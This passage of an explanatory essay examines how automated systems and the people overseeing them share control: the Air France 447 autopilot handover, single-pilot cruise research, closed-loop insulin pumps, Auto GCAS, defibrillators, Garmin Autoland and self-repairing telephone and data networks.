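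Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet and lost speed. The pilot monitoring noticed the climb and told the pilot flying to go back down, but the correction was too small. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound and continued for 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned it. The pilot flying added full thrust and kept pulling back, and the aircraft stalled.

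The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet per minute with its nose still up, and the stall warning had become misleading. The computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed was below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall. When the pilot flying eased the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again, as if the correct action had caused the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone aboard.

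AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the investigators, who listed "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path" among the causes. The handover from the autopilot helps explain why the pilots made those inputs. The autopilot disconnected because the speed data had become unreliable, so the pilots took over with the same bad data. While startled, they had to realize that the autopilot was off, work out which instruments to trust and control the aircraft by hand. They had not trained for manual flying with unreliable speeds at high altitude, where an aircraft responds more sharply to the stick than lower down.

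Other A330 and A340 crews had lost their speed readings in cruise and kept control, so the handover was survivable. In the first seconds it mostly required restraint, which is difficult when several alarms have just gone off.

Better displays might help. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on MAN4GEN, a European research project, describes extra cockpit pages that summarize how controllable the aircraft is, how well it can perform and how long it can stay in the air. Researchers there tried them in simulators. These pages could save a startled crew from piecing the situation together from separate alerts, although they would still depend on working sensors.

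### One pilot awake in cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps, so that long flights would need fewer pilots. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, requires two pilots at the controls of every passenger jet. It commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to study whether the proposed arrangement could be as safe.

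*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, June 2025) compares the two arrangements in about two dozen situations, from a routine briefing to an engine failure. The comparison draws on published research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment used an A320 simulator to study sleep, fatigue and boredom. The other, described in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025), used an A350 simulator in Munich to study normal flight and failures.

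EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, it "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" that flying with one pilot is as safe as flying with two. This is weaker than a finding that flying with one pilot is more dangerous by some measured amount. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of several planned systems, so the researchers could not test whether those systems would make up for the missing pilot.

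The first is *incapacitation*. A pilot can become confused or drowsy without collapsing. In a 1971 simulation, colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice subtle incapacitation, averaging 90 seconds. The researchers found no device that could do as well. An eye-tracking camera may fail in poor light or when the pilot wears sunglasses. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but that might be too late, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

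American records from the 1980s suggest how much a second pilot can matter. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) states that pilots became incapacitated on 51 scheduled airline flights, and that the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. Another 32 cases on charter and similar flights resulted in 32 deaths, all of them in single-pilot operations. These figures come from accident data, though, which may leave out lone pilots who recovered in time. They are also weaker evidence about the new proposal, since the second pilot would be asleep nearby rather than absent.

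In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. But the arrangement would also give pilots more chances to rest, and the study could not establish whether they would be more or less tired overall.

The sleeping pilot may also be slow to help because of *sleep inertia*, the grogginess after waking, which earlier research suggests can last up to 35 minutes. The A320 experiment did not find that it affected performance, but few crews took part. Pilots in the A350 experiment had trouble following a rule that kept the woken pilot out of decisions for a fixed time, and several called it unrealistic. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have only 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act usefully. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the problem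 and put on an oxygen mask within that time.

A lone pilot also has nobody to cross-check decisions. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot chose to divert to an unsuitable airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned. Software could check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found nothing that could replace a colleague for all tasks.

The last concern is *physiological needs*. Healthy pilots go just over two hours between toilet breaks on average, but the experiments assumed that one pilot would be alone at the controls for two and a half hours at a time. That pilot would have to stay belted in throughout or wake a colleague who might still be too groggy to take over.

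Both sides of this dispute can cite Air France 447. The pilot monitoring noticed the climb, which a lone pilot might have missed, but the two pilots did not prevent the stall. The accident is better evidence about whether resting crew can return in time, because the captain came back within about 90 seconds and was too late to prevent the stall.

The proposal has since lost momentum in Europe. EASA turned to "smart cockpits", new technology that would first have to be proven with two pilots aboard. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) then listed the rulemaking task as on hold. According to an addendum to the plan (EASA, 2025), a fully revised version would apply from 2027, so the priority could change again. Francis (2025), in the pilots' union article *RCO Update*, reports that there had been talk of an A350 flying with a reduced crew by 2026, and that supporters submitted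 no proposal to ICAO's 2025 assembly. The union credits its own campaign, but EASA's finding probably mattered at least as much. In December 2026, ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* announced that other transport unions were joining the campaign.

In the United States, the FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) ended a practice that had let some pilots fly two-pilot Cessna Citation jets alone. These jets had about twice the accident rate of similar Citations certified for one pilot. Because both groups flew with one pilot, the comparison doesn't measure the benefit of a second. The rate is also per aircraft rather than per flight, and the FAA had found widespread violations of the training conditions. The comparison does suggest that an aircraft designed for two pilots is a poor choice for a pilot flying alone.

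### Five minutes in an insulin pump

In type 1 diabetes the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose from the blood. Too much or too little insulin can be fatal. Too much can make a person confused or unconscious, sometimes within an hour or two, and too little can cause ketoacidosis, in which the body burns fat for energy and acids build up in the blood.

An automated insulin delivery system links a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump. Software adjusts the dose, and the pump delivers it through a thin line that ends under the skin. US regulators approved the first such system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in September 2016. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* (Jendle, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that it adjusts the dose every five minutes.

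The table shows two cycles of a simplified controller with invented numbers. The user's preset dose is 1.2 units an hour, or 0.1 unit per cycle. The target is 120 mg/dL (6.7 mmol/L), and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL. The software forecasts glucose by extending the latest trend for 30 minutes. It calculates the insulin needed to bring the forecast down to the target, subtracts any extra insulin already delivered that hasn't yet taken effect, and adds a tenth of the remainder to the preset dose.

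| | First cycle | Next cycle |
|---|---:|---:|
| Glucose reading (mg/dL) | 170 | 172 |
| Change over five minutes | +5 | +2 |
| Forecast for 30 minutes ahead | 200 | 184 |
| Insulin needed to reach 120 (units) | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Extra insulin yet to take effect | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Still missing | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| One-tenth of the missing amount | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Preset dose | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Dose delivered** | **0.20** | **0.15** |

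Glucose rose more slowly than the first forecast implied, so the second dose is smaller. If the pump did not subtract the insulin still active from earlier doses, it would keep adding insulin for a rise that those doses were about to correct, and glucose would later fall too far. Commercial systems use more elaborate formulas, but they also work in small steps.

The software also limits each dose. Suppose the limit here is 0.3 unit, three times the preset dose. A single false reading of 400 could then add at most 0.2 unit to the preset dose, which would lower glucose by only 8 mg/dL. But if the sensor kept reading 400 for an hour, the pump could add 2.4 units and lower glucose by nearly 100 mg/dL, enough to endanger someone whose true level was normal. Because the limit protects much less well against persistent errors, users still need to check with a finger-prick test when a reading doesn't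 match how they feel.

Alarms alert the user to problems the pump can't correct. In the trial that Jendle and colleagues report, the recommended settings were 70 mg/dL for the low alarm and 300 mg/dL for the high one. The pump can stop delivering insulin when glucose is falling, but it can't remove insulin already in the body, so the user has to eat or drink sugar.

If the sensor signal disappears, the pump returns to the preset dose, in this case 0.1 unit every five minutes. This is a reasonable default because the user then has an ordinary insulin pump and can often sleep through the change safely. By contrast, when the A330's autopilot disconnected, somebody had to fly the aircraft immediately. But the preset dose can be unsafe if glucose was already falling when the signal disappeared, because the pump keeps delivering insulin that the automation might have stopped.

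Users may spend several hours a day without the automation. In the trial, people who started with poorer glucose control had it running 78% of the time, so they had to manage without it for roughly five hours a day. The others had it running 85% of the time, which left roughly three and a half hours.

### Why users still announce meals

Most of these systems are "hybrid" closed loops because the user still enters the carbohydrates in each meal and the pump gives a larger dose in advance. The early dose is needed because food can raise blood glucose within about 15 minutes, while insulin delivered under the skin usually takes an hour or more to reach its full effect. The sensor adds several minutes of delay because it measures glucose in the fluid around cells, where changes lag behind those in the blood.

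Suppose the user in the example eats 60 grams of carbohydrate and needs one unit for every 10 grams, or six units. Limited to 0.2 unit above the preset dose per cycle, the automation would take 30 cycles, or two and a half hours, to deliver that much, and it would start only after glucose had begun to rise. A higher limit would speed this up, but a false reading could do more harm. Much of the late insulin would also act after the meal had been absorbed, which could cause low glucose.

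Announcing a meal gives the software information that the sensor can't yet provide. It also adds a way to make mistakes, since somebody who announces a meal and then doesn't eat it has taken insulin they didn't need.

### What the trials measured

Sue Brown and colleagues (2019) ran the pivotal trial of another system, Control-IQ. They randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 to 71 to six months with the automated system or with a pump and sensor that did not adjust insulin in this way. The main outcome, the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL, rose from 61% to 71% with automation and stayed at 59% in the comparison group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day.

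Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar, but the 112 people using the automated system contributed only about 56 patient-years. By the 3/*n* rule, that result is consistent with a true rate as high as around five per 100 patient-years. One person in that group had ketoacidosis after the insulin line failed.

Jendle and colleagues compared Medtronic's system with injections in 252 people. Among those who started with poorer control, HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months, fell 0.7 percentage points more with automation. Among the others, automation reduced the time below 70 mg/dL by more than an hour a day. Six of the authors worked for Medtronic, and children aged two to six all went into the automated group instead of being randomized. This calls for some caution, but the results agree with Brown's that automation improves glucose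 control. This trial was also too small to compare rare emergencies.

### More ketoacidosis in the registry

The best evidence on rare emergencies comes from a much larger study that Beate Karges and colleagues published in 2025. HealthDay's *Study Explores Effect of Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy on Diabetic Complications* (2025) reports that the German-led team followed 13,922 people aged two to 20 through a diabetes registry. About half used hybrid closed loops, and the rest used open-loop therapy, in which software does not continuously adjust the insulin.

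| Events per 100 patient-years | Closed loop | Open loop | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ketoacidosis | 1.74 | 0.96 | 1.81 |
| Hypoglycaemic coma | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.68 |

The rate of severe low blood sugar did not differ significantly between the groups. Automation was associated with fewer comas, perhaps because a pump that cuts insulin as glucose falls makes some lows less deep without preventing them. If these figures are taken at face value, 1,000 young people using closed loops for a year would have about three fewer comas and eight more cases of ketoacidosis. They would also have better average glucose, which should reduce damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves over decades.

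Brown's trial could hardly have detected the difference in ketoacidosis. Over 56 patient-years, the registry's closed-loop rate would produce about one case, which is what the trial had, and its open-loop rate would produce about half a case.

A blocked or dislodged line could explain some of the additional cases. Pumps use only fast-acting insulin, so the body has little in reserve, and ketoacidosis can develop within hours of an interruption. A person on injections usually also has long-acting insulin in the body. The pump can detect a blockage from the pressure in the line, but at a low delivery rate the pressure builds slowly. If the alarm sounded only after two units of insulin were trapped, a pump delivering 1.2 units an hour would take 100 minutes to trigger it. If the line has slipped out of the skin, the insulin leaks away and the pressure may not rise at all.

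Ordinary pumps have the same lines, so a blockage alone can't explain why closed loops had more ketoacidosis than other pumps. The automation would have to make the failure harder to notice or more harmful, and it plausibly could. As glucose rises, the software increases the insulin dose and records it as delivered. Its estimate of the insulin in the body grows while the true amount shrinks, and it may then hold back further doses because it predicts that glucose will fall. The user sees a high reading but waits, because the system normally corrects high readings by itself. The right response is to test for ketones, the acids that cause the condition, then inject insulin with a pen or syringe and replace the line.

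Because the study was not randomized, another possible explanation is that doctors gave closed loops to patients who were already more likely to develop ketoacidosis. The rate with closed loops was particularly high among patients with an HbA1c of 8.5% or more. Some of them may have ignored alarms or left lines in too long, which would fit the blocked-line explanation, but they may also have differed in ways unrelated to the pump. Recording whether the line had failed in each case of ketoacidosis would help to separate these explanations.

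## Devices that act when a person would be too late

The user of an insulin pump often has an hour or more to notice a fault. In April 2018 an F-16 pilot in the Thunderbirds, the US Air Force's display team, had about two seconds to start pulling out of a practice dive. The Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes how the pilot blacked out after a pull of more than 8 g, when the aircraft was about 3,500 feet above the ground and falling at roughly 640 feet per second. At that dive angle, it could not recover safely from below 2,300 feet. The pilot began to move the controls again about one second before the fatal impact.

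An unconscious pilot cannot follow a spoken order like those from TCAS, so some devices take the final action themselves or leave a person only a button to press.

### Fighters that pull up by themselves

In controlled flight into terrain, a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, usually while disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Fabara counts 34 such F-16 crashes in the US Air Force between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths, in *Keeping the warfighter safe* (2012). Most fighters could only warn the pilot. Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues argued in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (2011) that reducing crashes much further would require a system that also takes control.

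The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the path an aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at 5 g. It compares that path with a stored digital map of the terrain and does nothing as long as this recovery would still clear the ground. Shapiro writes in *Point of Recovery* that the system prompts the pilot when a crash is likely. If the pilot doesn't react, the autopilot flies the recovery and returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path.

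A fixed minimum altitude would not work nearly as well, because the height needed for a recovery varies with the steepness of the dive. At a steady 415 knots, an aircraft pulling up at 5 g loses about 1,800 feet from a 60° dive but only about 60 feet from a 10° dive, not counting any height lost while rolling upright. An alarm set for the steep dive would go off constantly in low flying, and one set for the shallow dive would come far too late in a steep one.

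Shapiro describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. The aircraft fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds, while the instructor in another F-16 repeatedly radioed the student to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and started the climb. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer's account of the system, describes a similar rescue of a student, who regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled up harder.

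### Why it waits

The designers worked to three requirements, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft uncontrollable, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put them in a new danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and keep close formation.
3. Prevent collisions.

Auto GCAS is a collision-avoidance system, but preventing collisions ranks last among its aims. Designers follow that ranking when the aims conflict. An earlier trigger would allow for larger errors in the map or the aircraft's position and might save a few more pilots. It would also pull aircraft out of intentional low passes, perhaps into the path of another aircraft in the formation. Pilots can override the system, and many probably would if it kept interrupting them, leaving them without protection when they needed it.

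According to Lockheed Martin, Auto GCAS starts the recovery only at the last moment when it can still avoid the ground. A pilot who is awake and knows where the ground is will nearly always pull up before the system acts. Pilots therefore rarely experience an unwanted activation, which is probably the main reason they came to trust the system.

Acting so late leaves little room for error. Flight tests that ended in 2010 included 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. The 3/*n* rule puts the failure rate below about 1 in 560, if the tests resembled real emergencies.

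The system was working by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the case for it and found that the study he had received left out flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates from it. With the hours added, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, rather than from combat or mechanical failure.

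### Counting the saves

Published counts of the aircraft and pilots that Auto GCAS has saved differ slightly. An Air Force spokesman quoted by Asia Times said it had saved 10 lives and nine aircraft. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and Lockheed Martin gives 13 and 12. Each count has one more pilot than aircraft, which a single save of a two-seat F-16 would explain. The counts probably differ because they date from different times. The Air Force also reviews each possible save before confirming it, which can take three months.

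Even the highest count may be out of date. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported in December that Lockheed Martin still gave that count as a minimum, but the company's page lists the same numbers next to plans for 2019 and 2020.

These claims are more credible than most counts of prevented accidents because Auto GCAS acts only when the pilot has almost no time left to notice and react. By contrast, anyone who credits a warning with saving an aircraft has to assume that the pilot would otherwise have missed the danger. The number of lives saved is less certain than the number of aircraft saved, because some pilots eject. The crashes from 1992 to 2004 caused 24 deaths in 34 accidents, and at that rate 12 crashes would have killed eight or nine people, not 13. But an unconscious pilot can't eject, so the saved pilots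 may have been in more danger than average.

AFRL also states that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. Checking that claim would require a count of crashes in which Auto GCAS was fitted, working and switched on, and the known accidents since its introduction don't provide one. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in November and December 2014 after becoming disoriented, but the Air Force had only begun fitting the system that September. The Thunderbirds crash was the kind of accident Auto GCAS is meant to prevent, but it counts as a failure of the system only if Auto GCAS was active on that aircraft.

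Auto GCAS needs precise navigation data, so a navigation failure could disable it just as the pilot loses track of the ground. The Aviationist's *Embedded GPS/INS Failure and Pilot Disorientation Led to 2023 F-16C Mishap* (2024) describes how an F-16 crashed off South Korea in December 2023 after the unit that supplied its position and attitude failed in cloud. The backup instrument was inaccurate, and the pilot became disoriented and ejected safely at 1,730 feet.

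Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy would fit the system to two of its carrier jets, the Super Hornet and the Growler, and Israel's F-16s are due to receive it too.

### How a defibrillator reads a heartbeat

Somebody using an automated external defibrillator can press a button but usually can't interpret a heart rhythm. Finding someone who can would take too long, since the chance of survival falls by roughly 7–10% with each minute a patient in cardiac arrest goes untreated.

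Only some of these patients need a shock. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's main pumping chambers quiver instead of beating. In ventricular tachycardia, they beat very fast, sometimes too fast to pump much blood. A shock makes most of the heart muscle fire at once, which gives the heart's natural pacemaker a chance to take over. It does not help a heart with no electrical activity, and in a healthy heart it can cause fibrillation.

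An automated external defibrillator plays a message telling everyone to stand clear, then records the voltage between its two pads for several seconds. Software filters out electrical noise and, in most designs, measures the waves' height, rate, regularity and width. A nearly flat trace rules out a shock. A normal beat produces a sharp spike followed by a quiet interval, while fibrillation fills the trace with irregular waves. Many devices compare several short stretches of the recording before they recommend a shock.

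On a typical public defibrillator, the shock button works only if the software has found a heart rhythm suitable for a shock, so a frightened bystander can't shock someone who has only fainted. The bystander attaches the pads and makes sure nobody is touching the patient, which the software can't easily check.

*The diagnostic accuracy of a shock advisory algorithm in automated external defibrillators* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared the recommendations of three defibrillator models in real emergencies with expert readings of the same rhythms. The software matched the expert reading for 601 of 619 shockable rhythms (97.1%) and 2,908 of 2,912 non-shockable ones (99.9%). It recommended four unsuitable shocks and missed 18 suitable ones. These figures exclude 410 analyses, about a tenth of the total, that the experts put in neither group.

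Movement and electrical interference are a concern because standard tests use clean recordings. The software detected such disturbances in 23% of the analyses. In those analyses it correctly classified 80 of 84 shockable rhythms and all 687 non-shockable ones, so the disturbances it detected caused few errors.

### When the operator is the weak point

A patient may not get a shock even when the device correctly recommends one. *Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use* (2001) covered 3,448 rhythms from cardiac arrests in Boston between 1995 and 1997, and assessed whether the patient received the right treatment. Specificity was again 99.9%, but sensitivity was only 81%. Of the 132 errors, two were unsuitable shocks and 130 were missed shocks. Operators caused 70 of the missed shocks, the devices caused 55, and five were unclassified. Those figures imply about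 684 shockable rhythms, so sensitivity would have been about 91% without the operators' errors.

The operator of a public defibrillator can prevent a needed shock by moving the patient during the analysis or by failing to press the shock button. Zijlstra and colleagues (2017) found that users did not press it in about 5% of the cases where the device recommended a shock. A fully automatic model warns people to stand clear and then delivers the shock itself.

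There is little evidence that fully automatic defibrillators work better than those with a shock button. Between 2015 and 2019, rescuers used one fully automatic model, the SAM 360P, on 41 patients in cardiac arrest. All 26 with a shockable rhythm received a shock immediately, and the device delivered one unsuitable shock in 236 analyses. But if users of a model with a button failed to press it 5% of the time, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that all 26 patients would get their shock. A larger comparison would also need to count people who were touching the patient during the shock, since preventing that is the best reason to keep the button.

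### An aircraft that lands itself

In October 1999 the pilots of a Learjet fell unconscious after the cabin lost pressure. The aircraft flew on for nearly four hours and then crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people aboard, including the golfer Payne Stewart. The Air Current reports that this accident inspired Emergency Autoland, a system for small aircraft made by Garmin and first certified in 2020.

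A pilot or passenger can start Autoland with one button. It can also start by itself, for example after another Garmin system detects low cabin pressure and flies a sustained emergency descent. The autopilot and automatic throttle first hold the wings level and the speed steady, or climb if there is high ground nearby. Meanwhile the software chooses an airport, taking into account runway dimensions, wind and rain, and plans a route to it. It broadcasts the aircraft's position and announces that the pilot is incapacitated. It then flies the approach, lands, keeps to the centre of the runway, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

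Autoland is not programmed to break off a landing and try again. It is also less reliable than the automatic landing systems on airliners, which have two or three of each important component and use specially equipped runways. Garmin argued that requiring the airliner standard, no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, would keep the system out of most small aircraft. Regulators largely agreed because the system was meant for aircraft whose pilots could no longer fly. Neither Garmin nor the regulators have disclosed which requirements the regulators relaxed.

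This argument is sound as long as the pilots really are incapacitated. Suppose Autoland fails in one landing out of 100. For passengers with an unconscious pilot and no flying experience, it replaces near-certain death with a 1% risk. For a crew who would fail in only one landing out of 1,000, using Autoland would be ten times as dangerous as landing the aircraft themselves.

Both pilots were conscious during Autoland's first emergency landing, on December 20, 2025. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* reports that a Beechcraft King Air carrying two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet over Colorado when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks immediately, but the emergency descent and Autoland started automatically. The aircraft landed safely near Denver while announcing that its pilot was incapacitated. Low cabin pressure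 was an imperfect proxy for an unconscious crew, much as a head in a surgical robot's viewer is an imperfect proxy for a surgeon who can see.

The pilots could have cancelled Autoland but left it on. Their company cited the "complexity of the specific situation" and said they were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. The aircraft's manual restricts Autoland to emergencies caused by incapacitation, though a captain may break any rule as far as an emergency requires. Their choice was defensible because they had just lost pressure and couldn't be sure what else was wrong. But the manual didn't mention that Autoland couldn't break off a landing, and the system let them use only the emergency radio frequency. Garmin had designed the system for passengers who needed to keep their hands off the controls. The FAA said it was investigating.

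### What one success proves

Garmin (2026) announced in October that more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reported that the activation on the King Air was still the only one recorded outside testing.

The 3/*n* rule does not work for a single trial, because it would give an upper bound of 300% on the failure rate. The exact calculation gives 95%, since a system that failed 95% of the time would succeed once in 20 attempts. A system that failed half the time would have a 50% chance of succeeding in a single trial. Even after success in 30 emergencies in a row, the upper bound would be about 10%.

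The 2,500 aircraft don't change this, because Autoland's record in emergencies depends on how many times it has taken over in one. The aircraft are better evidence that it rarely starts when it shouldn't. Most of the case that it works in an emergency therefore rests on Garmin's analysis of possible failures and on test flights, in which the company could choose the conditions and a pilot could step in.

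### When acting without approval makes sense

Automatic action suits Auto GCAS, defibrillators and Autoland for similar reasons. Each has a narrow trigger that it can measure. Doing nothing is very likely to be fatal, and acting on a false alarm usually does much less harm.

| | What triggers it | If nothing acts | If the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | The predicted recovery path barely clears the ground | A crash within seconds | A brief, unwanted pull-up |
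| Defibrillator | A shockable rhythm, after someone attaches the pads | Death, usually within minutes | An unnecessary shock, which can be dangerous |
| Autoland | A button, or a sustained emergency descent | A crash if nobody can fly | An unplanned landing, which a pilot can cancel |

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *L* the harm that acting would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm of acting on a false alarm. Acting is better when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when *p* exceeds *C*/(*C* + *L*). If acting on a false alarm does a hundredth as much harm as missing an emergency, acting is better when *p* is above about 1%.

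By that test Auto GCAS could act much earlier than it does. It can safely wait until the last moment because a recovery works just as well then, provided its data are accurate, and the danger is almost certainly real by that point. Waiting does more harm to a defibrillator's patient, so the software has to be accurate within seconds. Its false alarms are also less harmful than they sound, because many people who receive an unsuitable shock are already in cardiac arrest with a different rhythm. For Autoland, *L* is large only if nobody aboard can fly, so the case for it is much weaker when two pilots are conscious.

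MCAS on the 737 MAX also acted without approval and had a measurable trigger, but it did not meet the other conditions because it relied on one sensor at a time, a false alarm could crash the aircraft, and the MAX flies acceptably without it. A short deadline is not enough to justify acting without approval either. Some air-defence weapons have only seconds to stop a missile, but a false alarm can lead them to shoot down an airliner.

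## Telephone and data networks that manage themselves

When a digger cuts a telephone cable, equipment at both ends moves the calls to another path without anyone's approval. Networks act alone for the same reason as Auto GCAS or a defibrillator, but they do it constantly, and each decision usually matters much less.

### From a cut cable to a spare path

The equipment first has to detect the break. Light normally arrives through an optical fibre continuously, so a receiver can detect its loss within milliseconds. Some faults leave the light on, such as when a router (a device that forwards data towards its destination) freezes, so neighbouring routers also exchange short messages. If they send one every 10 milliseconds and treat three missed in a row as a failure, they detect the fault in about 30 milliseconds.

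Switching is fast because engineers or software have already worked out the spare path. Telephone companies in the 1990s laid many of their fibres in rings, so that traffic could go round the other way after a cut. The standard for those rings allowed 50 milliseconds for the switch. Data networks can switch as quickly by storing a backup route for each link. After the switch, their routers share the details of the break and recalculate the best routes across the network, which can take seconds.

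A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to even a simple signal. If an operator took ten seconds to approve switching traffic to a spare path, a link carrying 100 gigabits per second would lose 125 gigabytes of data. Approval would also add little, because after a false alarm the traffic usually just takes a longer route for a while. The main danger is that the diverted traffic can overload the spare path and spread the fault.

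People still decide where the network's cables run, how much spare capacity to buy and which failures the software should handle. They also constantly install new software and equipment, and they take over when the software can't classify a fault. Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage* describes such a handover in November 2023, when Optus, the country's second-largest telecom company, lost its whole network. Staff had to reboot about 100 devices at 14 sites by hand.

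### Five minutes a year

*Availability* is the share of time that a service works. Engineers often aim for 99.999%, or "five nines", which allows about 5.3 minutes of outage a year. An availability of 99.9% allows nearly nine hours.

Operators usually get from the lower figure to the higher one by adding spare paths. Suppose each of two paths works 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down for 0.1% of 0.1% of the time, or about 32 seconds a year. But if a tenth of each path's downtime comes from something they share, such as a trench, a power supply or a software version, that shared cause alone takes both down for 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. Adding a third path with the same weakness would hardly reduce that downtime.

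### What causes the outages

Kuhn (1997), in *Sources of failure in the public switched telephone network*, analysed large US telephone outages from April 1992 to March 1994, which companies had to report to the regulator. The study also weighted each outage by its length and the number of customers affected.

| Cause | Share of outages | Share of customer-minutes lost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mistakes by telephone company staff | 25% | 14% |
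| Mistakes by others, such as cutting a cable | 24% | 14% |
| Hardware | 19% | 7% |
| Software | 14% | 2% |
| Weather and other natural causes | 11% | 18% |
| Overload | 6% | 44% |
| Vandalism | 1% | 1% |

Software faults were fairly common but short, which Kuhn credited partly to the self-tests and recovery routines built into telephone switches. Although people were a leading cause of outages, Kuhn also found that human intervention was one key to the network's average availability of more than 99.999%.

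Two years is a short record for rare, very large failures, though, and it excludes the 1990 software fault that crippled AT&T's long-distance network. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted more than 1,000 large outages in 1990 and 1991. The local telephone companies, which had about 80% of them, named hardware and software as the main causes, while the long-distance companies mostly blamed cable cuts.

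Justin Meza and colleagues (2018) reported that in one month software repaired 99.7% of the faults in the Facebook switches that connect racks of servers, and 99.5% in the next layer up. Half of all the repairs were done by turning a port off and on again. In the core devices, which carry traffic for many more machines and where a mistake could do the most damage, the software repaired only 75% of faults, and people had to deal with the rest.

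Meza's thesis, *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019), expands on that work, which covers seven years and thousands of incidents inside the data centres. Maintenance caused 17% of the incidents that affected Facebook's services, hardware caused 13%, and wrong settings and software bugs together caused about a quarter. Another 29% had no established cause. These are mostly the failures that remain after the automation has handled the easy ones, so they are a poor measure of how often switches break.

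The share of disruption due to each cause can also vary widely from year to year. System failures were the most common cause of incidents in *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (2025), a report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, as they had been for years. But the most common cause doesn't always do the most damage. According to ENISA, human error caused 26% of incidents and 41% of the user-hours lost in 2020, but 90% of the hours lost in 2021, when system failures caused only 7%. One or two very large outages could produce a jump like that.

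### Changing a network while people use it

Because changes cause so many outages, companies try to make them in stages. Software first checks a proposed change for errors. Engineers then apply it to a small group of devices and monitor them for dropped calls or lost data. If the change works, they extend it to larger groups. If it causes problems, they roll it back, or restore the previous version, which is valuable because they can do it before they understand the fault.

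A small trial can easily miss a rare fault. If a bug affects one device in 1,000 each day, a one-day trial on 20 devices has only a 2% chance of revealing it. Across 10,000 devices, the same bug would affect about ten a day.

AT&T had a bug of this kind in software that it finished installing on its 114 long-distance switches in December 1989. The software seemed to work for about a month. On January 15, 1990, a switch in New York developed a minor fault and stopped taking calls for a few seconds while it reset itself, as designed. When it started sending calls again, neighbouring switches updated their records to show that it was back. If a second message arrived during that update, within about a hundredth of a second, the bug corrupted the neighbour's data. The neighbour then reset itself too, and its return could set off the same fault in others. About half of AT&T's long-distance calls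 failed over nine hours. Engineers stopped the cycle by reducing the message traffic between switches. Each switch had a backup processor, but it ran the same software.

On October 4, 2021, during routine maintenance, a Facebook engineer issued a command to measure spare capacity on the links between data centres, and it disconnected all the data centres. An automatic checking tool should have blocked the command, but it had a bug. Facebook's address servers, which direct users' devices to the right machines, then made the outage worse. Each was programmed to withdraw from the internet if it lost contact with the data centres, on the assumption that its own connection was faulty. That rule is sensible when a single server loses contact, but this time they all lost contact at once and withdrew together.

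Facebook's engineers knew fairly soon what had happened but could not undo it remotely, because their tools relied on the network that was down and the separate emergency network had also failed. They had to go to the data centres, where security measures slowed them down. The outage lasted about six hours.

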